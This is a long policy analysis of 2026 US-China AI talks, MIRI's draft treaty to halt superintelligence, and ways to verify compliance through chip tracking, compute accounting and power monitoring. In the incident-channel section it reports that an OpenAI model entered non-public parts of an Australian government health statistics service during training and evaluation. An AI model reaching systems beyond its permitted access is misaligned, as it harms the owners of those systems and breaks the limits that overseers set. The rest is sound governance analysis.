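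Officials soon gave different accounts of where the dialogue might lead. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents had agreed to use the dialogue well and to jointly prevent the misuse of AI (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

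### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 10, Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue so far, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also described a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan involved no commitment to slow AI development.

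China's state news agency covered the same speech more briefly. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) mentions a dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but leaves out the testing exchange and the alerts. A short news report omits many things, so this doesn't show that Beijing objected. Still, almost all the details of the plan come from the American side.

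On November 16, three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including those on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". China's foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but it described no agreed safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

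That day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. These positions are compatible if Trump wants each government to manage its own companies, but they leave little room for a treaty that limits both the United States and China.

On November 20, after returning to Washington, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's account of the meeting contains no such agreement. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with one, but he did not mention the armed forces.

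Bessent also described the military agreement in two ways. He first referred to "any military decisions," which would include a drone's choice of target. Later in the same interview, he said that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. Under that second version, a general could order an attack and leave thousands of drones to pick their own targets. Both governments had declined a broader declaration on military AI in February, so the narrower version seems more likely.

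### What the two governments have confirmed

The announcements fall into three groups: those both governments made, those only American officials made, and subjects on which neither announced anything.

| Subject | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent expects it | Not in the published outcomes |
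| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi called for human control of AI in general |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed, according to Trump | Not in the published account |
| Limits on development | None announced | None announced |
| Inspection or penalties | None announced | None announced |

The "minimum guardrails" come from an interview Trump gave NBC in Shenzhen. He said that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump described no rule that a company or government could follow or break, although the headline makes the guardrails sound like settled policy. He may have meant the military agreement that Bessent announced a day later, though Bessent did not connect the two.

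It is also unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date as of November 17. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the presidents' conversation there as the promised session. The published accounts of Shenzhen, however, describe no separate meeting of AI officials. A missed date would be a minor setback for a new forum, but the testing exchange can't begin until the specialists meet.

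The channel may not be working yet. On November 10, Bessent described it as something the US and China were still establishing. EconoTimes reports that public statements don't specify who would staff it, which incidents the two countries would have to report, or what should happen after an alert.

### What an incident channel can do

AI companies have already caused the kind of accident the channel is intended for. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. Australia is an American ally, but if an American laboratory's model broke into a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and might reasonably suspect an attack.

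A prompt warning could change how they read it. In a made-up example, Chinese officials initially think there is a 30% chance that such an intrusion is deliberate. Suppose they believe that the US government would report 95% of accidents before China noticed them, but only 5% of deliberate attacks, since a warning would spoil the attack. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, an early warning lowers the chance of an attack to

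(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 2%

A warning is much less convincing if it comes after China has found the intrusion, because an attacker who has been caught also has reason to call the intrusion an accident. If the United States would make that claim after 60% of attacks, the chance that the intrusion was an attack falls only to about 21%.

Under the same assumptions, if China expects to hear about 95% of accidents and receives no warning, the estimated chance of an attack rises from 30% to 89%. But a company may not yet have told its own government about an accident, or American officials may have thought it too small to report. A channel with no agreed threshold for reporting could therefore make some accidents look more like attacks than they would if there were no channel. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, similarly argues that without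 shared criteria for alerts and responses, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. They used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to explain naval movements. The Soviet nuclear arsenal still kept growing for another two decades.

A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the US defence secretary. Regular meetings may make refusals less likely, because officials who know their counterparts can call them when a formal channel fails. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Reuters before the September talks that even a channel for sharing observations about AI incidents would be an important starting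 point (ThePrint).

### Why it does not restrain a race

The incident channel can't restrain a government that wants to race. The penalty S in the deterrence inequality remains zero because the two governments have set no punishments. The channel also does little to raise p, the chance of detection, because each government decides what to report. A country could promptly report every accident while training the most powerful model it could build, and still comply with the agreement.

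The dialogue could help indirectly if AI development is an assurance game, because regular contact might make each side a little more confident that the other will hold back. But in the earlier example, a state that expected annihilation if it fell behind had to be about 93% sure of its rival's restraint before it would hold back too. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China won suggests that the American government sees its own position similarly. A few meetings a year won't make it that sure that China's laboratories are holding back.

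Exchanging testing methods might do more. If both governments ran similar tests and found the same dangerous behaviour in their own models, each might fear a catastrophe more. In the game-theoretic model by Roussel and colleagues, that greater fear can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Officials would have to share enough to make the results convincing without revealing how to copy a dangerous capability or exploit a model's weaknesses. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, but warned that distrust could hinder even that.

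### Unwilling or unable to trust

Each government has stated reasons for distrusting the other. The United States accuses Chinese companies of copying its models, and Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters before the September talks that Chinese officials had questioned whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

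Distrust was probably not the main obstacle in the talks, since neither government announced a proposed limit on training or releasing models, and nothing they published about AI in 2026 describes a dispute over how to check one. The negotiations over nuclear testing did stall over verification. By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted a full ban, but Moscow would accept no more than three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted at least seven.

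Judging by the public record, unwillingness to accept limits was a bigger obstacle than distrust, especially on the American side. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he objected to global regulation itself. He did not say that he would accept limits if he could be sure China would obey them. Private talks may have gone further, but nothing either side announced afterwards suggests that they did.

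China's willingness to accept limits is harder to judge. Xi has asked for more than Trump has, and in a July speech in Shanghai he called for shared governance rules and technical standards. But he has not publicly offered to limit Chinese developers in return for limits on American ones. Because China is behind, it has good reason to favour rules that would slow the leader, and Xi could call for them at little risk while Trump was certain to refuse. If the United States offered to accept limits verified by inspection, Xi's response would show whether he meant it.

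Distrust may also explain some of the unwillingness. A president who expects the other side to cheat has little reason to propose a limit, and may prefer talking about leadership to admitting fear of falling behind. The United States tightened chip controls just before Shenzhen, which fits either explanation, since it would want to withhold chips both from a rival it distrusted and from one it only wanted to beat. The controls were also the only measure announced that autumn that could slow AI development in either country, and Washington imposed them without China's consent.

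Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. After Shenzhen, the main issues left for that meeting were tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

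## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Private researchers have written a treaty to stop countries from building superintelligence, though no government has published one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. In November 2025, four members of its governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They wrote it for leaders who have come to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, and they accept that such leaders are not in power now. Many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, which the team considers far too high.

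An earlier version accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The two versions have nearly the same rules but put different governments in charge. In the book's version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a new international agency answers to a council of 15 states, which makes most decisions by majority vote. In the later version, the council consists of the United States and China, and each can veto any decision. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under them. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because those two countries lead in AI and no agreement could work without both.

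### Limits on training and chips

The main rules limit the size of training runs:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

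The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. Developers could keep running existing models but could not train new ones above the limit. The draft treaty limits further training of existing models separately because many of them are open-weight, and inspectors might at least be able to stop people from improving them much.

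Members would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to go into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them.

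The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even by the team's own estimates. Their appendix expects authorities to register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but to take until the second year to register the smallest.

### How long a forbidden training run takes

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run uses 40% of that, each chip contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and N chips reach the upper limit in

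10²⁴ / (N × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds

| Chips working together | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 660,000 | 38 seconds | 63 minutes |

So an owner of 16 unmonitored chips would have to run them continuously for five years to break the upper limit. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume that the chips reach 50% of their peak speed and use less precise arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed.

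The last row is Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Many of those chips arrived in small lots, but even a lot of 250 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months. If authorities recovered 99% of the chips, the remaining 6,600 could reach that total in about four days if someone pooled them.

Some chips that were never smuggled are also missing from the records. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It could not match 4.5 million of them to a particular company, though it attributed about 1.1 million of those to China. Starting from this count, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. They also compared eight proposals for AI agreements and expect that, as the number of chips needed for a dangerous cluster falls, finding hidden chips will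 become unworkable before the other controls do.

An owner could also split a large run among small sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each would reach the limit in 18 days if they worked as efficiently as one cluster, though ordinary internet connections would make that difficult. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but an inspector at any one site would find only a permitted number. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) describes runs spread over hundreds of sites as a possible route for well-funded private groups.

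Still, a training run that passes 10²⁴ FLOP would not necessarily produce superintelligence, because the team set the limit low to leave a margin. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit. The full 660,000 chips would need 44 days to train it, while the 6,600 still missing after 99% were recovered would need 12 years. The agreement can therefore tolerate some missing chips as long as dangerous training takes that much compute.

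### Why the limits would have to fall

It won't stay that expensive if research continues. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, close to the eight-month halving time given earlier. At that rate the thousandfold margin would disappear in a little over six years. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to cut both limits at the same pace:

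| Years after the start | Upper limit on training | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the limit would reach home computers within about three and a half to five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Gundlach and colleagues found that small clusters benefit less from better methods, so the table may exaggerate the pace for them.

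*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already provided for lowering thresholds as methods improved. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could cut the limits immediately in an emergency, but keeping a cut in place after thirty days would require approval from both the United States and China. To keep up with a threefold improvement every year, both governments would have to approve repeated cuts, each hurting their industries a little more.

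### Restrictions on research

The team would rather stop the improvement itself, so their draft restricts research as well as training. The research restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would decide which projects members must ban and which they need only monitor. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

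The team worries about sudden breakthroughs as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once. Another such discovery could make the limits obsolete before anyone had time to lower them. An approach that doesn't rely on large amounts of compute could also make them obsolete.

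Defining which research to restrict would be hard. The book's version restricts all research into AI methods other than machine learning, while the later version covers only work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. The later wording spares more harmless research but is vaguer, and scientists often don't know in advance what a method will lead to. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models safer, and it then helped turn language models into popular products.

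Such secrecy has an American precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works privately. The courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

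The number of people to monitor may be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a handful of them could work on a new approach with ordinary equipment.

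AI models can also do research. The team wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on training and worry less about what existing models were doing. That assumption looks weaker now that models can complete twelve-hour software tasks. Inspectors who interviewed researchers and tracked their jobs would learn little about research done by a model.

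### States outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but others did not, the next developer might need a couple of years. The draft is therefore much harsher on non-members than the Non-Proliferation Treaty is. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment to make them. Other fairly modern chips would need authorisation, including some made with technology from the early 2010s.

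States that joined would get access to supervised computing power, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. States that stayed out could face import bans on their AI services, then sanctions. MIRI also wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they move abroad to continue banned work.

These export controls would probably work better than the current American ones. China is now the main destination for smuggled chips, but as a founding member it would enforce the controls, and few of the remaining buyers could pay as much. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to cooperate too, since their companies supply the chips, memory and machines. The stock of chips outside the coalition would shrink as they wore out.

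MIRI acknowledges that outsiders could still undermine the treaty by recruiting researchers, hosting secret projects for members, or finding training methods that need fewer chips. But it thinks a state with little computing power would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

### From questions to force

A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which the other would have to give within five days. The council could then order an inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions.

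The last step is what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Any member could take them on credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the target had joined the treaty. Except in an emergency, the member would have to try milder measures first. It would also have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action.

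Ordering an inspection requires consensus on a council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. Each could presumably also veto a finding that it had broken the rules. In a dispute between the two, the formal procedure would provide few steps between a request for clarification and one side acting alone. The book's version avoids this problem by letting a majority of the 15 states order an inspection, but the two countries would be less likely to accept that.

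### A member considering a covert project

Consider a member state that values superintelligence at 100, provided it can control it. If the coalition destroys the project in time, the state loses the prize and also suffers sanctions and the loss of its chips, which together cost it 50. In the deterrence inequality, S is then B + 50, and the state holds back if

p ≥ B / (B + 50)

With B at 100, p must be at least 67%. Suppose the coalition has an 80% chance of discovering the project in time. It might then act against a weak state 90% of the time, which makes p 72%, enough to deter. It might act against a nuclear power only 30% of the time, which makes p 24%, too low to deter.

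B also depends on how much the state fears its own project. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that stopping is realistic once leaders understand the danger. They accept that some leaders may not, and that a treaty needs enforcement for that reason. Suppose the state would count losing control of the system as a loss of 1,000, and thinks this has probability q. Then

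B = 100 × (1 − q) − 1,000 × q

If q is above about 9%, B is negative and the state wouldn't want the project even if nobody punished it. With p at 24%, the threat of punishment lowers that threshold only to about 8%. On these made-up numbers, enforcement would deter the weak state whatever it believed, but a nuclear power would hold back mainly because of its own fear.

Suspicion could undo even that, because a state that thinks its rival is cheating no longer sees abstaining as safe. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that goes ahead because it fears China. Scher and colleagues say the two main threats to their agreement are covert state projects and countries that never join. They concede that leaders might end up weighing the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

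### Withdrawal

A member could leave with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face force if it tried to build superintelligence.

All this depends on cooperation from a government that has just decided to leave the treaty. By Epoch AI's figures, the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee has the computing power of roughly 1.2 million H100s. If the United States expelled the inspectors, it could use that one site to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 25 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

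They suggest stronger options. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or keep important data centres in third countries. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would give the most warning, because a state that wanted to race might need a decade or more to rebuild. The team rejected this so that people could keep using existing models, and chose a less disruptive agreement that a large member could break out of quickly.

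### Why anyone would join

Critics doubt that the United States would sign. It leads in AI, and the team admits that their agreement would require it to give up that lead and would hurt industry and financial markets. Trump's statements in 2026 suggest that his administration would refuse even far weaker limits.

MIRI replies that political will is often missing until a crisis or a change in public opinion produces it. The 1963 test ban, which came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, supports this. MIRI also describes a gradual path in which the two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels and give notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September resembles the secure channels in this plan, but neither government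 has offered to announce its training runs.

### Force between nuclear powers

The military clause attracts the most criticism. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could start a nuclear war, and a promise made years earlier not to retaliate would do little to prevent it. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but most international lawyers don't think that right covers an attack on a threat that doesn't yet exist. A state that never signed the treaty also hasn't agreed to allow such strikes or to refrain from retaliating.

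MIRI argues that states which understood the danger might attack even without written rules, and that such rules would make attacks rarer and more limited. If everyone knows which activities will bring an attack, fewer governments will provoke one by accident. That is plausible for smaller states. Iran's case is less encouraging, because bombing its nuclear sites left inspectors knowing less than before. Between the United States and China, the clause on attacks might matter mostly as a statement of how seriously each took the danger, since neither could rely on the other to enforce the clause.

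### Abuse of the monitoring powers

Inspectors would see developers' code and training data, and governments would interview researchers and track their employment. A government could use these powers to steal secrets or harass people it disliked. The draft would bar inspectors from taking data away, require member countries to log access to it, and let whistleblowers claim asylum abroad. These safeguards protect companies from foreign spies better than they protect researchers from their own governments, whose officials could oversee the interviews.

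Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse. They say that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power. But they also think nobody yet knows how to control one. If they are right, a small group is unlikely to seize power this way, and the case for accepting the surveillance rests mostly on preventing extinction.

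### Lost benefits and the way out

Under the agreement, general-purpose AI would stop improving, possibly for decades. People would keep today's models, and the technical body could approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. But people would lose any benefits that better general models might have brought, and nobody can say how large those would have been.

Some researchers who share MIRI's fears would rather slow and supervise AI progress than halt it. They argue that safety research advances faster when people can study strong models and use them as assistants. The team replies that a model able to solve the hardest safety problems might already be too dangerous to trust.

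The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once safety researchers have a record of success over many years, experts agree that their methods work, and governments can prevent misuse. They designed it to last because leaders can shorten a long halt if the problems prove easier than expected. But relaxing the rules would need the consent of both the United States and China, so whichever was behind could keep them in place to hold back the other. The draft also contains no test for whether the safety problem has been solved, so the two governments would have to judge that themselves, and each would have a stake in the answer.

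## Checking whether a country is keeping an AI agreement

To check that a country is keeping an agreement to limit AI training, other governments have to establish that its declared data centres do only permitted work and that it has no undeclared ones. Declared sites are much easier to check because inspectors know where they are and can count the chips or have them switched off. To do the same at an undeclared site, inspectors first have to find it among millions of ordinary buildings.

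Much of the disagreement about whether governments could verify an AI agreement comes from treating the inspection of known sites and the search for undeclared ones as a single problem. AI Frontiers is optimistic because it envisions inspectors working inside known companies, questioning staff and using AI agents to search company documents. Anthropic's warning that training runs are easier to conceal than missile silos applies mostly to undeclared sites.

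The main methods differ in how ready they are and in how much they reveal about the country under inspection:

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and supply-chain tracking | Missing chips, and new chips on their way to undeclared sites | Usable now, with access to factories and sales records | Who owns how much computing power |
| Location checks on chips | Chips that have left their declared area | Needs chips with stronger security | Each chip's rough position |
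| On-site inspection | Wrong chip counts, unauthorised equipment, forbidden work | Usable now | Potentially everything on the site |
| Replaying recorded work | False statements about what chips computed | Small prototypes | Code and data, though ideally only to machines in a sealed room |
| Network monitoring | Chips working together on a training run | Prototypes | Traffic volumes or the data itself, depending on the design |
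| Power monitoring | Undeclared sites, and work that doesn't match its description | Utilities have meters; sensors for data centres are in development | Electricity use |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Usable now | Only what is visible from above |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that someone knows about | Usable now | Whatever staff disclose |
| Intelligence | Any violation | Already in use | Whatever the agencies can collect, without consent |

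*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking compliance by how much cooperation they need. Satellites need none, inspectors need permission to enter, and checks built into chips need rules about how companies make the chips. A suspected country can therefore block many of the most informative methods.

### Counting and locating chips

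Most proposals start with chips because chips are physical. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that large clusters of hardware are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The supply chain is also narrow. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make almost all the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC does nearly all the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Inspectors at these companies' plants could record each new chip and track it to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if members controlled all new chips this way, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

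Records of existing chips are less complete. Many chips have no known owner, and even a sales record often doesn't show where a chip is now. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a catalogue built from satellite images and permits, is meant to cover only the largest sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, those sites house about 15% of the chips.

Governments could demand better records. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly. Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group thinks the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. That looks ambitious if smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, as the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* implies. Even if governments traced every chip that wasn't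 smuggled, they would have to trace half of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5%. The smuggled share will shrink as companies install more chips, so the target may become easier to reach.

A location check uses a chip's response time to estimate where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is not in mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because busy networks also cause delays.

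Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, like location checks because they require no visit and need not reveal more than a chip's general area. The checks depend on keeping each chip's secret key secure, which Scher and Thiergart think would probably require better chip security or an extra processor beside each chip. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays. Installing it is optional, so the customers who would most worry an inspectorate could decline. Inspectors could achieve much the same result today by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

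### What declared chips are doing

Inspectors who know where a country's chips are still need to find out what the chips compute. Under one approach, called compute accounting, each data centre keeps a register of its chips' work. Inspectors then check that any unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

The difficulty of checking compliance depends heavily on the compute limit. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, can perform about 10²⁵ operations a month. That is ten times the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so to rule out a training run that reaches the limit within a month, inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the chips' time. Over a year they would have to account for more than 99%, because small amounts of unexplained time add up. With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, they could leave much more time unexplained,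 since the whole site would need about eight years to reach it.

To test the register, inspectors can replay some of the recorded work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one design. Devices called network taps record the traffic between chips and commit the operator to a digital fingerprint of it, which would reveal any later changes. Inspectors pick parts of the record at random, and computers in a room with no outside connection rerun that work and compare the results. The design also controls what information leaves the room. The sample can be small. If 1% of the records are false, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

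Replaying work exactly is hard because chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation depending on the order in which they add numbers. Engineers can largely control this for inference, which means running a finished model. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argued that training is harder because each step depends on earlier ones, and that random checks deter cheating only if alarms reliably indicate it. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 10,000 checks at an honest site would produce about ten false accusations.

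Other methods reveal less about what the chips are being used for. Inspectors could divide a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128 and restrict the connections between groups. The links could still carry text to and from users but would be too slow for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. A single group of 128 H100s could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so the method is better suited to limits higher than MIRI's.

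Power readings can also help inspectors tell training from inference, because the two draw electricity in different patterns. Scher and Thiergart doubted that such readings alone could classify a chip's work if a state was trying to disguise it. Parshall cites more recent research by Kimpson and colleagues that distinguishes training from inference using readings from a data centre's meter. This makes power readings more useful as one check among several, though a state might still be able to disguise the work.

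Security features inside the chips could in principle give the most precise record, and companies already use some versions of them to protect their data. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that each government would have to trust features designed by a foreign supplier, and that insecure chips might need replacing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering by states as an open problem, along with privacy, cost and the time needed for large-scale production.

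Cryptographers can prove that a computer ran a given program without revealing the program's secrets, which would suit rival governments well. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call such proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI, so they favour security hardware.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a tiny sample, but the result makes physical sense, because the cooling for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hospital's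 or a hotel's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

Even when analysts have found a site, they can only roughly estimate its capacity. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the true cooling capacity can be twice or half its estimate. Epoch AI also says that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. These problems arise even when nobody is hiding the sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out an actively concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

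Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use that much on average, and very few of them use it so steadily, because most businesses close at night. British Columbia's power company did a similar search for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity at sites of roughly the same size. It compared readings along its lines with customers' meters and cut the theft by more than 80%.

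Grid data would not single out every site, so Parshall also works out how many random inspections would be needed. Suppose someone spreads a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 131 small sites, and inspectors have a list of 235,000 places that could hold one. If they visit about 5,300 of these over two years, each hidden site has a 2.3% chance of a visit. The chance that they reach at least one is 1 − 0.977¹³¹, or about 95%. That takes around 2,650 inspections a year. Less favourable assumptions about where the chips might be raise the number:

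| Size of the forbidden run | Inspections a year for a 90% chance | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33,000 | 40,000 | 53,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 5,400 | 6,700 | 9,800 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 620 | 800 | 1,200 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The table assumes that inspectors always recognise the chips when they visit. If they recognised them only half the time, they would need roughly twice as many visits.

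A more serious limitation is that Parshall assumes inspectors can trust the electricity data. A government looking for a private group on its own territory usually can, but foreign inspectors who suspect the government itself would be relying on meters it controls. Parshall's figures therefore support the idea that the United States could police its own companies and criminals under a treaty, but they are much less informative about whether China could catch the United States breaking it, or vice versa.

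### Informants and intelligence

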